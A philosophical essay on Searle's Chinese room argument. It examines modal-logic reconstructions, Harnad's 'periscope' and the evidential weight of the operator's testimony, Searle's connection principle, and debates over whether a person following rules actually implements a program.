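Several philosophers have tried to settle the matter by restating the argument in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Damper did so in 2006, using a general scheme for thought experiments by the philosopher Roy Sorensen. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, describe his version. In ordinary language it consists roughly of five claims that are supposed to be inconsistent:

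- Strong AI is true.
- If strong AI is true, then running the Chinese program necessarily brings understanding.
- If that were so and Searle ran the program by hand, Searle would understand Chinese.
- It is impossible that Searle would understand Chinese.
- It is possible for Searle to run the program by hand and to pass for a native speaker.

Searle gives up strong AI, and his critics can each give up one of the other claims.

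Mulder and Muller showed that the five claims are consistent. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, "if A were so, B would be so" is about the possible worlds where A is so and which are similar enough to ours. If there are no such worlds, the conditional is true by default. Suppose Searle runs the program only in worlds too unlike ours to count. Then it is possible for him to run it, and the conditional about him is true by default, but he need not understand Chinese in any world.

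Mulder and Muller made the claims inconsistent by adding the premise that if A is possible, and B would be true if A were, then B is also possible. In symbols, this is (◇A ∧ (A □→ B)) → ◇B, where ◇ means "possibly" and □→ means "if it were so that …, it would be so that …". With this premise, if strong AI is true and it is possible for Searle to run the program, then it is possible for him to understand Chinese, which contradicts the fourth claim.

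Someone who believes in a second subject can accept the repair and reject the third claim. On their view, if the program were enough for understanding and Searle ran it, someone other than Searle would understand Chinese. The scheme assumes that the understanding would have to be his.

One could change the third claim to "someone or something in Searle would understand Chinese". The fourth claim would then have to be that it is *impossible* for anyone or anything in Searle to understand Chinese. This is stronger than step 4, which is only that nothing in him does. Harnad conceded that a second mind is logically possible, so not even he could accept the fourth claim if "impossible" means logically impossible.

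Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, put the argument differently. The first six premises only describe the room and its occupant, who knows no Chinese. The seventh is that if all this is possible, then syntax, the handling of symbols by their shape, is not sufficient for mental content. The eighth is that all this is possible.

Shaffer thought Searle could establish that the occupant lacks the mental states of a native speaker. But to refute strong AI, Searle also has to assume that *if* the occupant lacks them, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. This assumption goes from one person's lack of understanding to a general conclusion, which is much the same gap as the one between steps 3 and 4. Shaffer also agreed with Searle that the usual systems replies beg the question, because they merely assert that the occupant or the room understands Chinese.

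To avoid this, Shaffer imagined a world like ours except for one law of nature, by which meaning emerges from sufficiently rich systems of syntax. The occupant in that world understands no Chinese because her system is too simple, but with a richer one she would. So her failure to understand doesn't show that syntax is never sufficient for meaning. Shaffer added that the actual world has many emergent properties, such as liquidity, and he saw no special reason to think that emergent meaning is impossible.

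In this example the occupant herself would come to understand Chinese. Shaffer says one could make the same point about the room, but he doesn't need a second subject and gives no reason to believe in one.

Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread the scope of a major premise. Shuyi Feng (2020), in *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument*, explains the disagreement as one between "never" and "not always". Shaffer took Searle to say that syntax never produces meaning, and a single possible world where it does would refute that claim. Nute takes "syntax is not sufficient" to mean only that syntax doesn't always produce meaning. That is true if there is even one possible world with syntax and no meaning, so Shaffer's imaginary world doesn't refute it.

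Feng agrees with Nute about what the premise says, but argues that neither philosopher has shown whether it is true. If "sufficient" means sufficient in every possible world, Shaffer has to show that there could be a world in which syntax is necessarily sufficient for meaning. In the standard modal system S5, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so he would then have shown that syntax is sufficient in every world. He can't show this just by imagining such a world or finding no contradiction in it. Nobody has found a contradiction in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, or in its denial, yet one of them must be contradictory.

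However, Shaffer's imaginary world depends only on a law of nature, and laws of nature might differ between possible worlds. A computationalist could therefore accept that syntax occurs without understanding in some possible world, and claim only that the right program produces understanding in ours. Nute's reading does not count against this weaker claim.

Nute would need a possible case of syntax without meaning. The Chinese room looks like such a case, and Feng equates the question of whether the occupant understands Chinese with the question of whether there is any meaning in the imagined world. But Shaffer's six premises about the room imply only that the occupant knows no Chinese. They would all still be true if a second subject in her head spoke it fluently.

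## What the operator's testimony can show

Harnad believed that nothing in the operator understands Chinese, largely because of what the operator would tell us. Ordinarily a person can report only on his own mind. Harnad thought that computationalism, if true, would let a person find out about other minds too.

### Searle's periscope

A woman with a toothache knows that she is in pain because she feels it. Her dentist can watch her wince and even scan her brain, but he can't feel her pain, so he can't check for it the way she can. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, argued that it has no solution, because the only way to know whether another body has a mind is to be that body.

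He didn't think we could infer other minds the way physicists infer superstrings, either. Some theories in physics don't work unless superstrings exist. But everything we could observe about a human body and its brain is equally compatible with its having a mind and with its only behaving as if it had one. In practice, we give other people the benefit of the doubt because they behave much as we do.

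We can't normally observe whether another system understands anything. But if computationalism is true, a person who runs the right program must produce the same understanding of Chinese as a computer that runs it, and he can tell us whether he notices himself understanding anything. Harnad called this way around the problem "Searle's periscope".

Running the program by hand doesn't tell the operator whether a particular computer understands Chinese. Harnad wrote that it might, just as surely as a stone might. But if the computer does understand Chinese, the operator can say that its program isn't the reason, because he is running the same program and doesn't understand Chinese.

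The periscope also doesn't work on every machine. If a robot's understanding depended on its cameras and motors as well as its program, a person who took over only the calculations would not be the whole system. His failure to understand would be little evidence about whether the robot understands. Harnad saw two ways to protect a machine from the periscope. The machine's defenders can give up computationalism and admit that its mental states don't depend on its program alone, or they can admit that its states aren't mental at all.

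The second subject offers a third way out. A computationalist can maintain that the program alone produces understanding, and that understanding is mental, but deny that the operator is the one who understands. The periscope needs this assumption:

*If running a program produces understanding, whoever runs the program is the one who understands.*

If we grant the assumption, the operator's ignorance of Chinese shows that running the program produced no understanding; otherwise, it shows only that running the program gave *him* none. For minds that a program produces, the assumption supports the same inference as the part-to-whole premise, from the operator's lack of understanding to the whole system's.

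If one body can hold two subjects, being that body is not enough to rule out a second mind, because one might be the wrong subject. This is easy to miss in Harnad's description. He wrote that to know whether another body has a mind, one would have to be that body, and that Searle manages this by running the same program.

The operator's testimony does count against some of Searle's opponents. Anyone who says that the computer itself understands must explain why a man who takes over the computer's job does not. The title of Schank's 1978 paper makes this claim. The testimony doesn't count against people who believe in a second subject, because they never said that the computer itself would understand.

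Harnad also can't easily rule out a second mind on the operator's word, because he holds that nobody can observe any mind except his own. On that view, the operator can't observe that there is no other mind in his head. Harnad could appeal to plausibility instead, as he did with the stone, but then the periscope supports only step 3, that the operator himself doesn't understand.

### Three denials

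The operator might tell us any of three things in English:

- "I do not understand Chinese."
- "I feel no other mind."
- "There is no other mind in me."

The operator is in a very good position to know whether he understands Chinese. Harnad (2012), in *Minds, Brains and Turing*, compared this knowledge to Descartes' certainty that he was thinking. A man with a toothache can't be wrong that he feels something, even if the pain comes from an infected eye or the tooth is gone. Harnad thinks that understanding a language also feels like something, and that the operator knows he lacks this feeling when he handles Chinese characters. In Harnad's view, he can therefore deny with "Cartesian certainty" that he understands them.

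Being certain of what you feel isn't quite the same as being certain of what you understand, though. Harnad admits that a person may feel he is talking sense when he is jabbering nonsense. But he finds it incredible that someone could write meaningful letters for 40 years while feeling the whole time that they were nonsense.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Hauser argued in 2002 that Searle showed a Cartesian bias when he inferred from "it seems to me quite obvious that I understand nothing" that he really understood nothing. Descartes had made a similar mistake when he inferred that he could exist without his body because he could clearly imagine doing so. People who understand a language normally know that they do, so an operator who lacked this awareness would be unusual, but it wouldn't follow that he understood nothing.

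Hauser is right that the inference isn't valid without the further claim that understanding is always conscious, and Harnad agreed that the force of Searle's argument depends completely on that claim. Harnad allowed that a person may "know" a phone number he can't recall, if his fingers can still dial it. But he thought a lifetime of letters written this way would be more like sleepwalking or speaking in tongues than understanding a language.

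The operator's behavior also supports his denial that he understands Chinese. He can't translate a Chinese sentence or act on a warning in Chinese. If he does understand the language, his understanding affects only his ability to return the right characters, which the rules already explain. So his denial is very strong evidence, though not infallible.

Even if Hauser's doubt is justified, it doesn't support the case for a second subject. It suggests that the operator himself may understand Chinese, which would be a reason to reject step 3. Someone who believes in a second subject accepts step 3 and can also accept Harnad's claim of Cartesian certainty.

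"I feel no other mind" is also a report about the operator's own experience. He is the best judge of whether it is true, but he is no authority on what it shows. People sometimes feel sure that someone is standing behind them when nobody is, and sometimes fail to notice someone who is there. It is also unclear what a second mind would feel like. Perhaps the operator would have moods he couldn't explain, or think in words he had never learned. He should expect such signs only if the second mind's thoughts tended to affect his own.

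Penrose, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that such an understanding would surely "impinge" on the operator's consciousness. His objection has some merit, because the operator consciously performs every step of the work that is supposed to produce the second mind. One might think that he could hardly overlook what those steps amount to.

A defender of the second subject can answer that it does affect the operator, in a form he doesn't recognise. Suppose the Chinese speaker is trying to remember a cousin's name. The operator notices only that he has to compare one shape with a long list of others, fail to find a match, and start again with a different list. A hard question in Chinese might take him a whole afternoon and give him a headache. He would be aware of every step in the Chinese speaker's thinking, but he would experience it as work on shapes, with no way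 of knowing that they had anything to do with a cousin.

Computationalism gives us no reason to expect a second conscious mind to affect the operator in some further way, though Penrose could insist that it would. If carrying out the program is enough to produce that mind, nothing else has to happen in the operator's head, and the program doesn't specify any extra mood or stray thought. Penrose didn't believe that computation could account for consciousness, partly because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems. Anyone who agrees with him already has a reason to reject the second mind, whatever the operator notices.

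"There is no other mind in me" is a different sort of claim, because it isn't about the operator's experience. It is more like "I have no gallstones". Many people with gallstones feel well, so feeling well doesn't give anyone special authority to say he has none.

The operator knows the whole program by heart, so he understands this process in his head better than most people understand what happens in theirs. But a programmer who had studied the same rules on paper would know them just as well. Neither could tell from the rules whether running them produces a mind, unless they already had a theory of what produces minds.

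### What a denial is worth

A denial can still be evidence when the speaker has no special authority. If gallstones usually hurt, a man who feels no pain is less likely to have them. Similarly, the more likely the operator would be to notice a second subject, the more his denial counts against there being one.

The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that someone gives the hypothesis of a second subject a probability of 0.20 before hearing from the operator. Let H be the hypothesis and D the operator's statement that he notices no other mind. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives:

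P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / [P(D | H) × P(H) + P(D | not H) × P(not H)]

Here P(D | H) is the probability that the operator would deny noticing anything if there were a second subject. Suppose first that he would certainly deny noticing anything whether or not there was one. Then P(D | H) and P(D | not H) are both 1, and the probability of a second subject given his denial is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80) = 0.20, the same as it was before.

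If an operator with a second mind in his head would notice it 30 per cent of the time, and an operator without one would never think he had noticed one, then P(D | H) is 0.70. The probability that he hosts one is then 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.80), or about 0.15. If he would notice it 90 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 0.02. So Penrose's objection matters a great deal if he is right that the operator would notice a second mind.

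How much we would learn by asking more operators depends on whether their chances of noticing a second subject are independent. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing his own, and ten of them noticed nothing, the probability that they had second subjects would fall below 0.01. But the 30 per cent might instead express our uncertainty about whether operators can notice second subjects at all. In that case either all ten would notice or none would, so ten denials would be no stronger evidence than one, and the probability would stay at about 0.15.

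Harnad, who regarded the second mind as science fiction, would object to the starting probability. He wrote that even creationism could survive with the help of such ad hoc speculations, meaning ones invented only to save a theory. Someone who starts with a probability of one in a million will not worry about whether the operator's denial lowers it. But that person's conclusion then rests almost entirely on the low starting probability, which has to come from something other than the operator's testimony.

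The complaint about ad hoc speculation also raises the fair question of what could count as evidence against the existence of a second subject if no report from the operator could.

Evidence other than the operator's testimony might count against a second subject. A man's failure to feel gallstones may be no evidence that he has none, but an ultrasound scan can still show that he has none. Similarly, someone might show that the operator isn't really running the program, or find good evidence for a theory of mind on which no program could produce a subject. Either result would remove the reason for believing in a second subject, and neither depends on what the operator feels.

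Harnad can't easily demand more than this. On his own account of other minds, no observation could show that the woman next door has no mind, yet he doesn't think believing in hers is ad hoc. He can point out that she resembles us in many more ways than a second subject would, since she has her own brain and body, while we know the second subject only through written answers. This is a good reason to be less confident about the second subject.

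The critic is also right that the operator's denial doesn't support the belief that he hosts a second mind. That hypothesis predicts his denial, but so does the hypothesis that he has only one mind. If he would say the same thing in either case, his denial leaves the probability at 0.20.

### The other witness

The Chinese answers can also contradict what the operator says in English. Harnad imagined a Chinese pen-pal who, after exchanging letters with the operator for 40 years, asks him in Chinese whether he understands the language. The reply would have to be something like "What an absurd question!", with a reminder of all those letters. If someone asks the operator in English, he says he can't understand a word of Chinese.

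Harnad believed the operator's English answer. He thought that if a man spoke in tongues, made consistent sense, and sincerely said he didn't understand what he was saying, we would naturally conclude that he had multiple personality disorder. But Harnad noted that the personalities in this disorder usually emerge one at a time. The operator can also explain that he writes the letters by following rules.

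This explanation is true, and people who believe in a second mind accept it. They and their opponents disagree only about whether it rules out a mind that means what is written in the letters. A neurologist who knew enough might explain every movement of a Chinese woman's tongue as she spoke without mentioning what she meant, but she would still have meant it. So a complete account of how someone's words are produced doesn't by itself show that nobody means them.

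According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle granted that if a robot looked and behaved enough like us, it would be rational and even irresistible to suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would drop this supposition if we could explain its behaviour without supposing a mind, especially if we knew that the robot ran a formal program. In the operator's case, we know from the start that the Chinese answers come from a formal program.

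Searle also distinguished two kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something. A thought about hamburgers has it in its own right, whereas the written word "hamburger" has it only because people take the word to mean something. Some critics objected that the symbols in the room have meaning because they are Chinese writing. Searle answered that their meaning exists only in the minds of people who can read them. On this view, the Chinese "yes" is not a witness's statement, although it reads like one.

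Harnad (1990), in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, made a similar complaint in his reply to the computer scientist Michael Dyer, who had used a "multiple personality" argument against Searle. Harnad described how people project an interpretation onto something, such as tea leaves or a dream, and when challenged, defend it with more of the same interpretation. He suspected that people who found a mind in the Chinese answers were doing this by reading the characters as the words of someone who understands, and then offering those words as evidence that someone did.

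The comparison with tea leaves is a poor one because the program can answer follow-up questions for 40 years and tea leaves can't. Still, the program's "yes" is poor evidence on its own, since the program would produce it whether or not there was a mind. A programmer could change that reply to "No, I only match shapes" and change nothing else. The program would then fail the Turing test, but it would be odd to think that changing one line had removed a mind.

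The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example from 2024. ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether it understood English words. Minutes later, when asked about Searle, it replied that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense". At least one answer must be wrong if "understand" has the same sense in both, and neither shows what, if anything, the system understands.

If the Chinese answers are evidence of a mind, the evidence must lie in the whole performance and in how the program produces it. Searle's opponents argued that we have no better evidence that other people have minds. Searle replied that the issue was what he was attributing to others when he said they had mental states, not how he knew they had them. Hauser, who wrote the article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that whether a computer can think is itself a question about another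 mind, so how we know about other minds is relevant.

Both sides risk assuming what they want to prove. We can count the Chinese answers as testimony only if we already believe that someone is testifying, and if we dismiss them because nobody is there, we assume that there is no second subject. Searle's maxim "always insist on the first-person point of view" doesn't help us choose, because a second subject in the same head would have its own first-person point of view.

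The Chinese answers show why a sincere denial might be worth little. Suppose someone asks in Chinese whether the writer of those answers shares his head with an Englishman who can't read them. Unless the writer had somehow learned about the operator, he would surely say no. If the writer exists, his denial is sincere but false, because the operator is certainly there. Two subjects in one head could each be sure of being alone. This doesn't show that the operator is wrong to deny a second mind, but he would deny it even if there were one.

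Questioning the operator doesn't settle whether he hosts a second mind. In a debate he published with colleagues, Hayes suggested interrupting the operator in English with "How's it going?" while he was working on a Chinese answer. The operator might complain that he was trying to keep track of the rules, or he might react like a Chinese speaker who had heard strange noises. Hayes also considered asking in Chinese what was in the left trouser pocket. The reply might deny any knowledge of trousers, or the operator's hand might move to check the pocket without his knowing why.

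If the operator's hand moved by itself, he could notice this sign of a second mind. But in Searle's Chinese room, the rules tell him only which characters to hand back, and he moves his hand because he has decided to follow them. If he leaves for coffee, the Chinese letter stops mid-sentence. This shows that he controls the body and that the second subject, if there is one, depends on him to keep following the rules. It might still be a mind even though he can interrupt it.

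### The connection principle

Searle's "Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion and Cognitive Science" appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1990 and was written, according to Harnad, to mark the tenth anniversary of the Chinese room argument. The article defends the connection principle, which holds that an unconscious state is mental only if it is accessible to consciousness in principle. This seems to cast doubt on any understanding hidden from the operator.

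A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is the capital of France. She isn't thinking about it, but she could if she woke up. Her brain also regulates her blood pressure, but that process could not become a conscious thought. On Searle's principle, the belief is an unconscious mental state, while the regulation of her blood pressure is only a brain process.

The principle fits Searle's wider view that the mind consists of conscious experiences "right down to the ground", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that Searle confused having a meaningful state with being aware that one has it. If Dennett is right, a state might have meaning even if nobody could ever become conscious of it.

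If the principle is true, however, it is a problem for the idea that the operator himself understands Chinese unconsciously, as is Harnad's demand that unconscious understanding be potentially conscious. The operator could take Chinese lessons, but they would give him an understanding he didn't have before. Anyone who thinks the operator already understands Chinese must explain what stops him from noticing, and how he could notice if that obstacle were gone. In the debate that Hayes and colleagues published, Harnad saw no such possibility for a man who had merely memorised meaningless symbols.

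The second subject's understanding, by contrast, could be conscious. When the Chinese speaker remembers his porridge, he may be as conscious of it as the operator is of his toast. The principle requires that a mental state be accessible to consciousness, and the Chinese speaker's memory would be accessible to his own. The principle doesn't require that the operator have access to it too.

To rule out the second subject, Searle would need the stronger principle that every mental state in a person's head must be accessible to *that person's* consciousness. That principle would follow if each head could hold only one subject, but that is what the two sides disagree about.

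If Searle's connection principle is true, people who credit a program with understanding but not consciousness can't claim that it produces a second subject that understands Chinese but could never be conscious of anything. They would have to claim that the subject can be conscious. This is a much bolder claim, and anyone who finds it less likely should lower their initial probability that a second subject exists.

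A computationalist can avoid the bolder claim by rejecting the principle, but that weakens the case for a second subject in another way. If there can be understanding that nobody could ever become conscious of, perhaps the operator himself has it, as Hauser suggested. Then we wouldn't need a second subject to explain who understands the Chinese.

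## Whether a person following rules is running the program

The understanding is supposed to come from the operator's running the program, whether it belongs to a second subject or, unconsciously, to the operator himself. Step 2 of the argument simply assumes that he runs it. If he doesn't, computationalism gives us no reason to expect anything in him to understand Chinese, so his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against computationalism.

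Harnad needs step 2 because Searle's argument fails without it. Anyone who thinks computationalism would put a second mind in the operator's head also needs it. Hayes, a computationalist, rejects step 2.

### Being caused to obey and choosing to obey

A programmer looking for a mistake in her code sometimes works through it with pencil and paper. She notes that x has become 17, that the next line would therefore move a robot's hand to the right, and so on. In a debate he published with colleagues, Hayes said that such a programmer is only simulating a run of the program, and he thought the same of Searle's operator.

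Hayes regarded it as a metaphor to say that a computer reads and obeys instructions. When an instruction reaches the processor, electrical signals physically cause certain gates to open and close. In his view, the operator differs from the computer because he literally reads the rules, understands the English and chooses to follow them, and he can decide to stop at any moment.

Perlis replied that computers also pause programs. An operating system can put one program aside to work on another, and a user can suspend a program by pressing two keys, but nobody concludes that the program wasn't running before the interruption.

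Harnad thought that an implementation only has to go through the right states according to the right rules, whatever causes it to do so. He imagined an abacus with a single bead that moves only once, a movement people interpret as "Life is like a bagel". He asked whether it mattered if a finger or a machine moved the bead. With more beads, a person and a machine could both do arithmetic for years and go through exactly the same states. The person might quit and the machine might break down, but he did not think this difference mattered. He counted human decisions among ordinary physical causes, so for him working out a sum on paper could be a short-lived run of a pocket calculator's program.

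Block similarly said that deciding to obey a set of rules exactly is one way of becoming a mechanism that is caused to obey them.

Hayes did not accept that a decision is the right kind of cause. If he read a novel, thought deeply about life and became a monk, he doubted that the novel would have caused his decision, or that his family could successfully sue the publisher. But most people who read a novel don't become monks, while a trained clerk who reads "rub out the cross" nearly always does so. If almost everyone who read the novel became a monk, the family would have a much stronger case. The example shows that the novel's effect is unreliable, but a rule can have a reliable effect even when a person decides to follow it.

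Hayes's better reason concerned explanation. Computationalism appealed to him because it suggested how a purely physical machine could respond to the meanings of symbols. A chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside it doesn't explain how a machine can play chess. Similarly, if a word processor corrected grammar only when Searle was running it, Hayes would not call that an implementation in the usual sense. He said that nobody can yet give a complete physical account of a person following rules, so calling such a person an implementation begs the question.

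However, the person hidden in the chess machine supplies the skill at chess, and Searle would supply the grammar, whereas the operator in the Chinese room supplies no Chinese. He only compares shapes and follows instructions in English, and Searle assumes that an electronic computer can run the same program without him. A complete explanation of the mind would have to replace the operator with a mechanism, but the program might still be running while he is there. Harnad also objected that we should be able to define running a program without mentioning minds, even to exclude them.

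The philosopher Jerry Fodor took a position close to Hayes's in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to count something as running a program only if the symbols themselves directly cause what happens next, with no person in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" criticism of his argument. He said that Fodor treated the man's intention to carry out the steps as the very reason he wasn't carrying them out, and that Fodor gave no argument for this. A computationalist who defines running a program so that it excludes people must explain why a mind should depend on the difference.

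### Interrupting the operator

Hayes allowed that the operator could really run the program in one case, if the rules became so familiar that his brain "compiled" them, as a computer translates a program into its own machine code. But Hayes thought the operator would then fall into a kind of trance whenever somebody spoke to him in Chinese. To hold a conversation, the program would need his jaw, vocal tract, hearing and attention, leaving him little of his nervous system. Hayes compared this to a spirit taking over a medium, or to one of a patient's rival personalities taking control.

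His questions about interruptions were meant to distinguish this case from ordinary rule-following.

| Test | If the operator consciously follows rules | If the program has taken him over |
|---|---|---|
| During a Chinese question, someone asks him in English how it is going | He tells them to shut up, because he is keeping track of the rules | He reacts like a Chinese speaker who knows no English |
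| Someone suggests in English that they forget the rules and get a coffee | He may agree and abandon the Chinese question | He ignores the suggestion, or asks in Chinese what the strange noises are |
| Someone asks in Chinese what is in his left trouser pocket | He hands back whatever characters the rules prescribe, not knowing that the question is about his trousers | He denies all knowledge of trousers, or his hand goes to the pocket without his knowing why |

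Hayes thought that an operator who tells people to shut up isn't running the program, so his failure to understand Chinese doesn't matter. If the operator is running it, Hayes thought the most natural description was a split personality. He therefore allowed for two minds in one head, but not for one of them patiently working through the rules while the other spoke Chinese.

Block expected a good implementation to carry on with the Chinese. The operator's saying "Shut up" in English would reveal a defect, but a defective implementation is still an implementation. Hayes asked when it was supposed to have become defective. The operator might have a good reason for the outburst, such as protecting his memory of the Chinese symbols. A busy computer might likewise flash its screen when someone touches the keyboard, although that isn't part of the program it is running. This comparison helps Block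 more than Hayes, because the computer is still running its program.

Harnad thought these tests did not matter. With enough practice, the operator might follow the rules as absent-mindedly as people drive while talking, but Harnad saw no reason why this should turn a simulation into a real run. He accused Hayes of disqualifying the operator as a witness until he fell asleep, and then attributing to him whatever Hayes had wanted to attribute all along. He also found the question about the pocket unfair, because the Turing test involves only symbols going in and coming out, and finding out what is in a pocket takes a hand.

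Harnad said that split personality normally has causes like sexual abuse in childhood, and that memorising rules was not enough to produce it. Hayes replied that nobody has evidence about what memorising such a program would do to a person, since the feat is a fantasy.

Hayes predicted that the man would go into a trance because he assumed that the man's states would have to correspond to those of the computer's hardware, which would leave him hardly a person. But a program doesn't have to use every state of the thing that runs it. A laptop can run a clock and a word processor at the same time. If the man's brain can also do two things at once, he can run the program and complain about it.

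### A stricter definition

Two arguments suggest that a system may need to do very little to run a program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. In 1990 Searle argued that the wall behind his desk could be interpreted as running WordStar, a word-processing program. If they were right about programs in general, the operator would be running the Chinese program and every other program even in his sleep, and so would every ordinary object around him.

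Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, examined Putnam's argument, which can be illustrated with a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 and a program that only switches back and forth between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because outside radiation and gravity keep changing it slightly. We can therefore group its states from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A and the rest as B. The rock has then gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the program requires.

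Chalmers objected that the rock only happened to go through this sequence. If its surroundings had been slightly different, it might have gone from state A to a state we hadn't labelled. To run a program, a system must be such that it would go from state A to state B however it had got into state A. It must also be such that it would make the right transition from each of the program's other states, including those that never come up. Chalmers compared a system that doesn't meet this requirement to a videotape of his life, which goes through the right sequence of events but can't respond to anything.

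Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper that he wrote in 1993, gives a full definition. Suppose that a program consists of rules of the form

(S, I) → (S′, O′),

meaning that if the program is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O′. A physical system runs the program if there is a mapping *f* from the system's physical states, inputs and outputs to those of the program, such that for every rule:

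*if f maps the system's present state s to S and its present input i to I, then s and i together reliably bring about a new state s′ that f maps to S′, along with an output o′ that f maps to O′.*

Most programs also have states made up of many separate values, such as the symbols in a computer's memory. Chalmers required each of these values to correspond to an independent element of the physical system. A system with 1,000 elements that can each have 10 values has 10^1000 possible overall states, and it must be disposed to behave correctly in every one. Chalmers concluded that extremely few physical systems run any given program of this complexity, and saw no reason to think that Searle's wall was one of them.

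### An operator who stops or makes mistakes

For the operator, the state S consists of his place in the program and the symbols he has to remember at that point. The physical state *s* is whatever in his brain makes him remember them, and the input is the character in front of him. He satisfies the definition if, in that state and given that character, he would reliably hand back the right characters and remember the right new symbols.

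The operator must also be disposed to respond correctly to questions that nobody asks. An actor who had memorised the right characters for fifty questions could give the same answers as the operator. But if someone changed one of the questions, the operator would follow a different rule, while the actor would have no correct answer memorised.

Chalmers's definition allows causes that work through a person's decisions. He wrote that a brain can be programmed by "the laborious means of conscious serial rule-following", although he considered this ability fairly incidental. On this definition, the operator runs the program as long as he follows the rules reliably enough.

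The operator might get bored and leave for coffee, and then the right next state doesn't follow, but the same is true of a computer if somebody unplugs it. Chalmers required the transition to happen in "all (or perhaps most)" situations and left open whether to make an exception for extraordinary circumstances. We can treat the operator's willingness to go on, like the computer's power supply, as a condition for the program to run at all. If he comes back and still remembers every symbol, he can continue from the same step. If he has given up on the question, as in Hayes's test, that run is over, but this doesn't mean that it never began.

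A man who followed the rules only when he was in the mood would be different, since his next step would depend as much on his mood as on the program. Mistakes matter because they also make his steps depend on something other than the program. The definition requires reliable transitions but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, and computers occasionally make errors too. A wrong symbol might change one word of an answer, or it might send the operator to the wrong rule and make the rest nonsense.

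The internalised version may have a further problem that the original room doesn't. In the room, each stored symbol can have its own slip of paper, and the man can replace one slip without touching the others. Once he has memorised everything, the symbols must be independent elements of his brain. Chalmers considered it natural to meet this requirement by giving each symbol its own physical region, though he allowed for alternatives. Nobody knows whether a person's memories of millions of symbols would be separate in this way. If they weren't, and no alternative would do, the man would be running the program when he used the paper but not when he worked from memory, and Searle's answer to the systems reply would fail.

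This requirement is probably too strict. If the man can recall each symbol separately and change it without disturbing the others, his memories seem independent enough, wherever his brain stores them.

The operator's brain already does whatever produces his own mind, but that doesn't prevent it from also running the Chinese program. Chalmers accepted that one system can run many programs at once. His desktop computer, for example, was running a text editor and a clock. The philosopher Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation even allow one system to run several complex programs at once. If running the right program is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Shagrir takes this as a reason to doubt that running a program is enough. A definition of implementation that is strict enough to exclude rocks and walls therefore still leaves open the possibility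 of a second mind in the operator.

### The operator's job

Haugeland accepted that the operator runs the program, but thought the operator's ignorance was irrelevant because he is only the implementer. Hayes thought it was irrelevant because there is no implementation. These views are incompatible, but a computationalist can still argue, without choosing between them, that Searle's argument fails either way. If the operator isn't running the program, computationalism implies nothing about him, and if he is, it doesn't imply that the understanding will be his.

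Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, also thought that Searle had looked for understanding in the wrong place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her 1988 remark that computational psychology does not credit the brain with "seeing bean-sprouts or understanding English". People see and understand things, and their brains make this possible. When Searle imagined himself inside a robot, doing the work of its brain, he was describing a brain that understands English, which Boden considered a category mistake.

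Boden also pointed out that the operator, unlike a computer's processor, is a conscious agent. The thought experiment invites us to adopt the operator's point of view, and she was not surprised that we miss the larger picture from there. We could not do the same with an ordinary processor, which has no point of view. Hayes, like Perlis, thought Searle's argument would plainly fail if a machine took the man's place.

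Boden's observation helps explain why the example is so persuasive, but it doesn't show that the operator isn't running the program. A conscious agent can do a job that doesn't require consciousness, as a night watchman does when he turns on the lights at dusk, which a light sensor could also do.

### Programs that the room cannot run

Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, objects that there are programs the Chinese room cannot run at all. This is a different issue from whether the operator runs the program he is following. Filipovic (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, calls the criticism atypical because Sprevak agrees with Searle that there is no understanding in the room. Sprevak's objection therefore doesn't require a second mind.

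Sprevak thinks that Searle relied on the Church–Turing thesis. According to this thesis, roughly, a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can work out anything that a step-by-step procedure can. A man with enough paper can do whatever a Turing machine can do, but Sprevak argues that he still can't run every program, and that the thesis doesn't justify thinking he can. If Sprevak is right, one can accept everything Searle says about the room and still believe that understanding consists in running some program that the room can't run.

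Two programs can reach the same answers by different steps, as in an example that Chalmers used for another purpose. One machine outputs zero whatever number it receives. Another does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero in either case. Their outputs are always the same, but only the second machine tests for primes. The Church–Turing thesis is about which answers a procedure can reach, not which steps it takes. The operator might therefore give the same Chinese answers as a computer while running a different program.

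For example, a program might specify that a thousand values change at the same moment. The operator has to change them one after another, keeping a note of the old values until he finishes. After each round he has the same thousand values as the computer. Whether he has run the same program or only imitated it depends on whether the simultaneous change is part of the program or just a feature of the computer.

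Someone who uses this objection to defend computationalism should say what kind of program produces understanding and why a man with a rulebook can't run it. Otherwise the objection looks like an exception made only for Searle. Harnad made a similar complaint to Hayes, that if mental states require a particular kind of computer, they no longer depend on the program alone. Sprevak's objection avoids this problem if the required feature belongs to the program.

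### How long it would take

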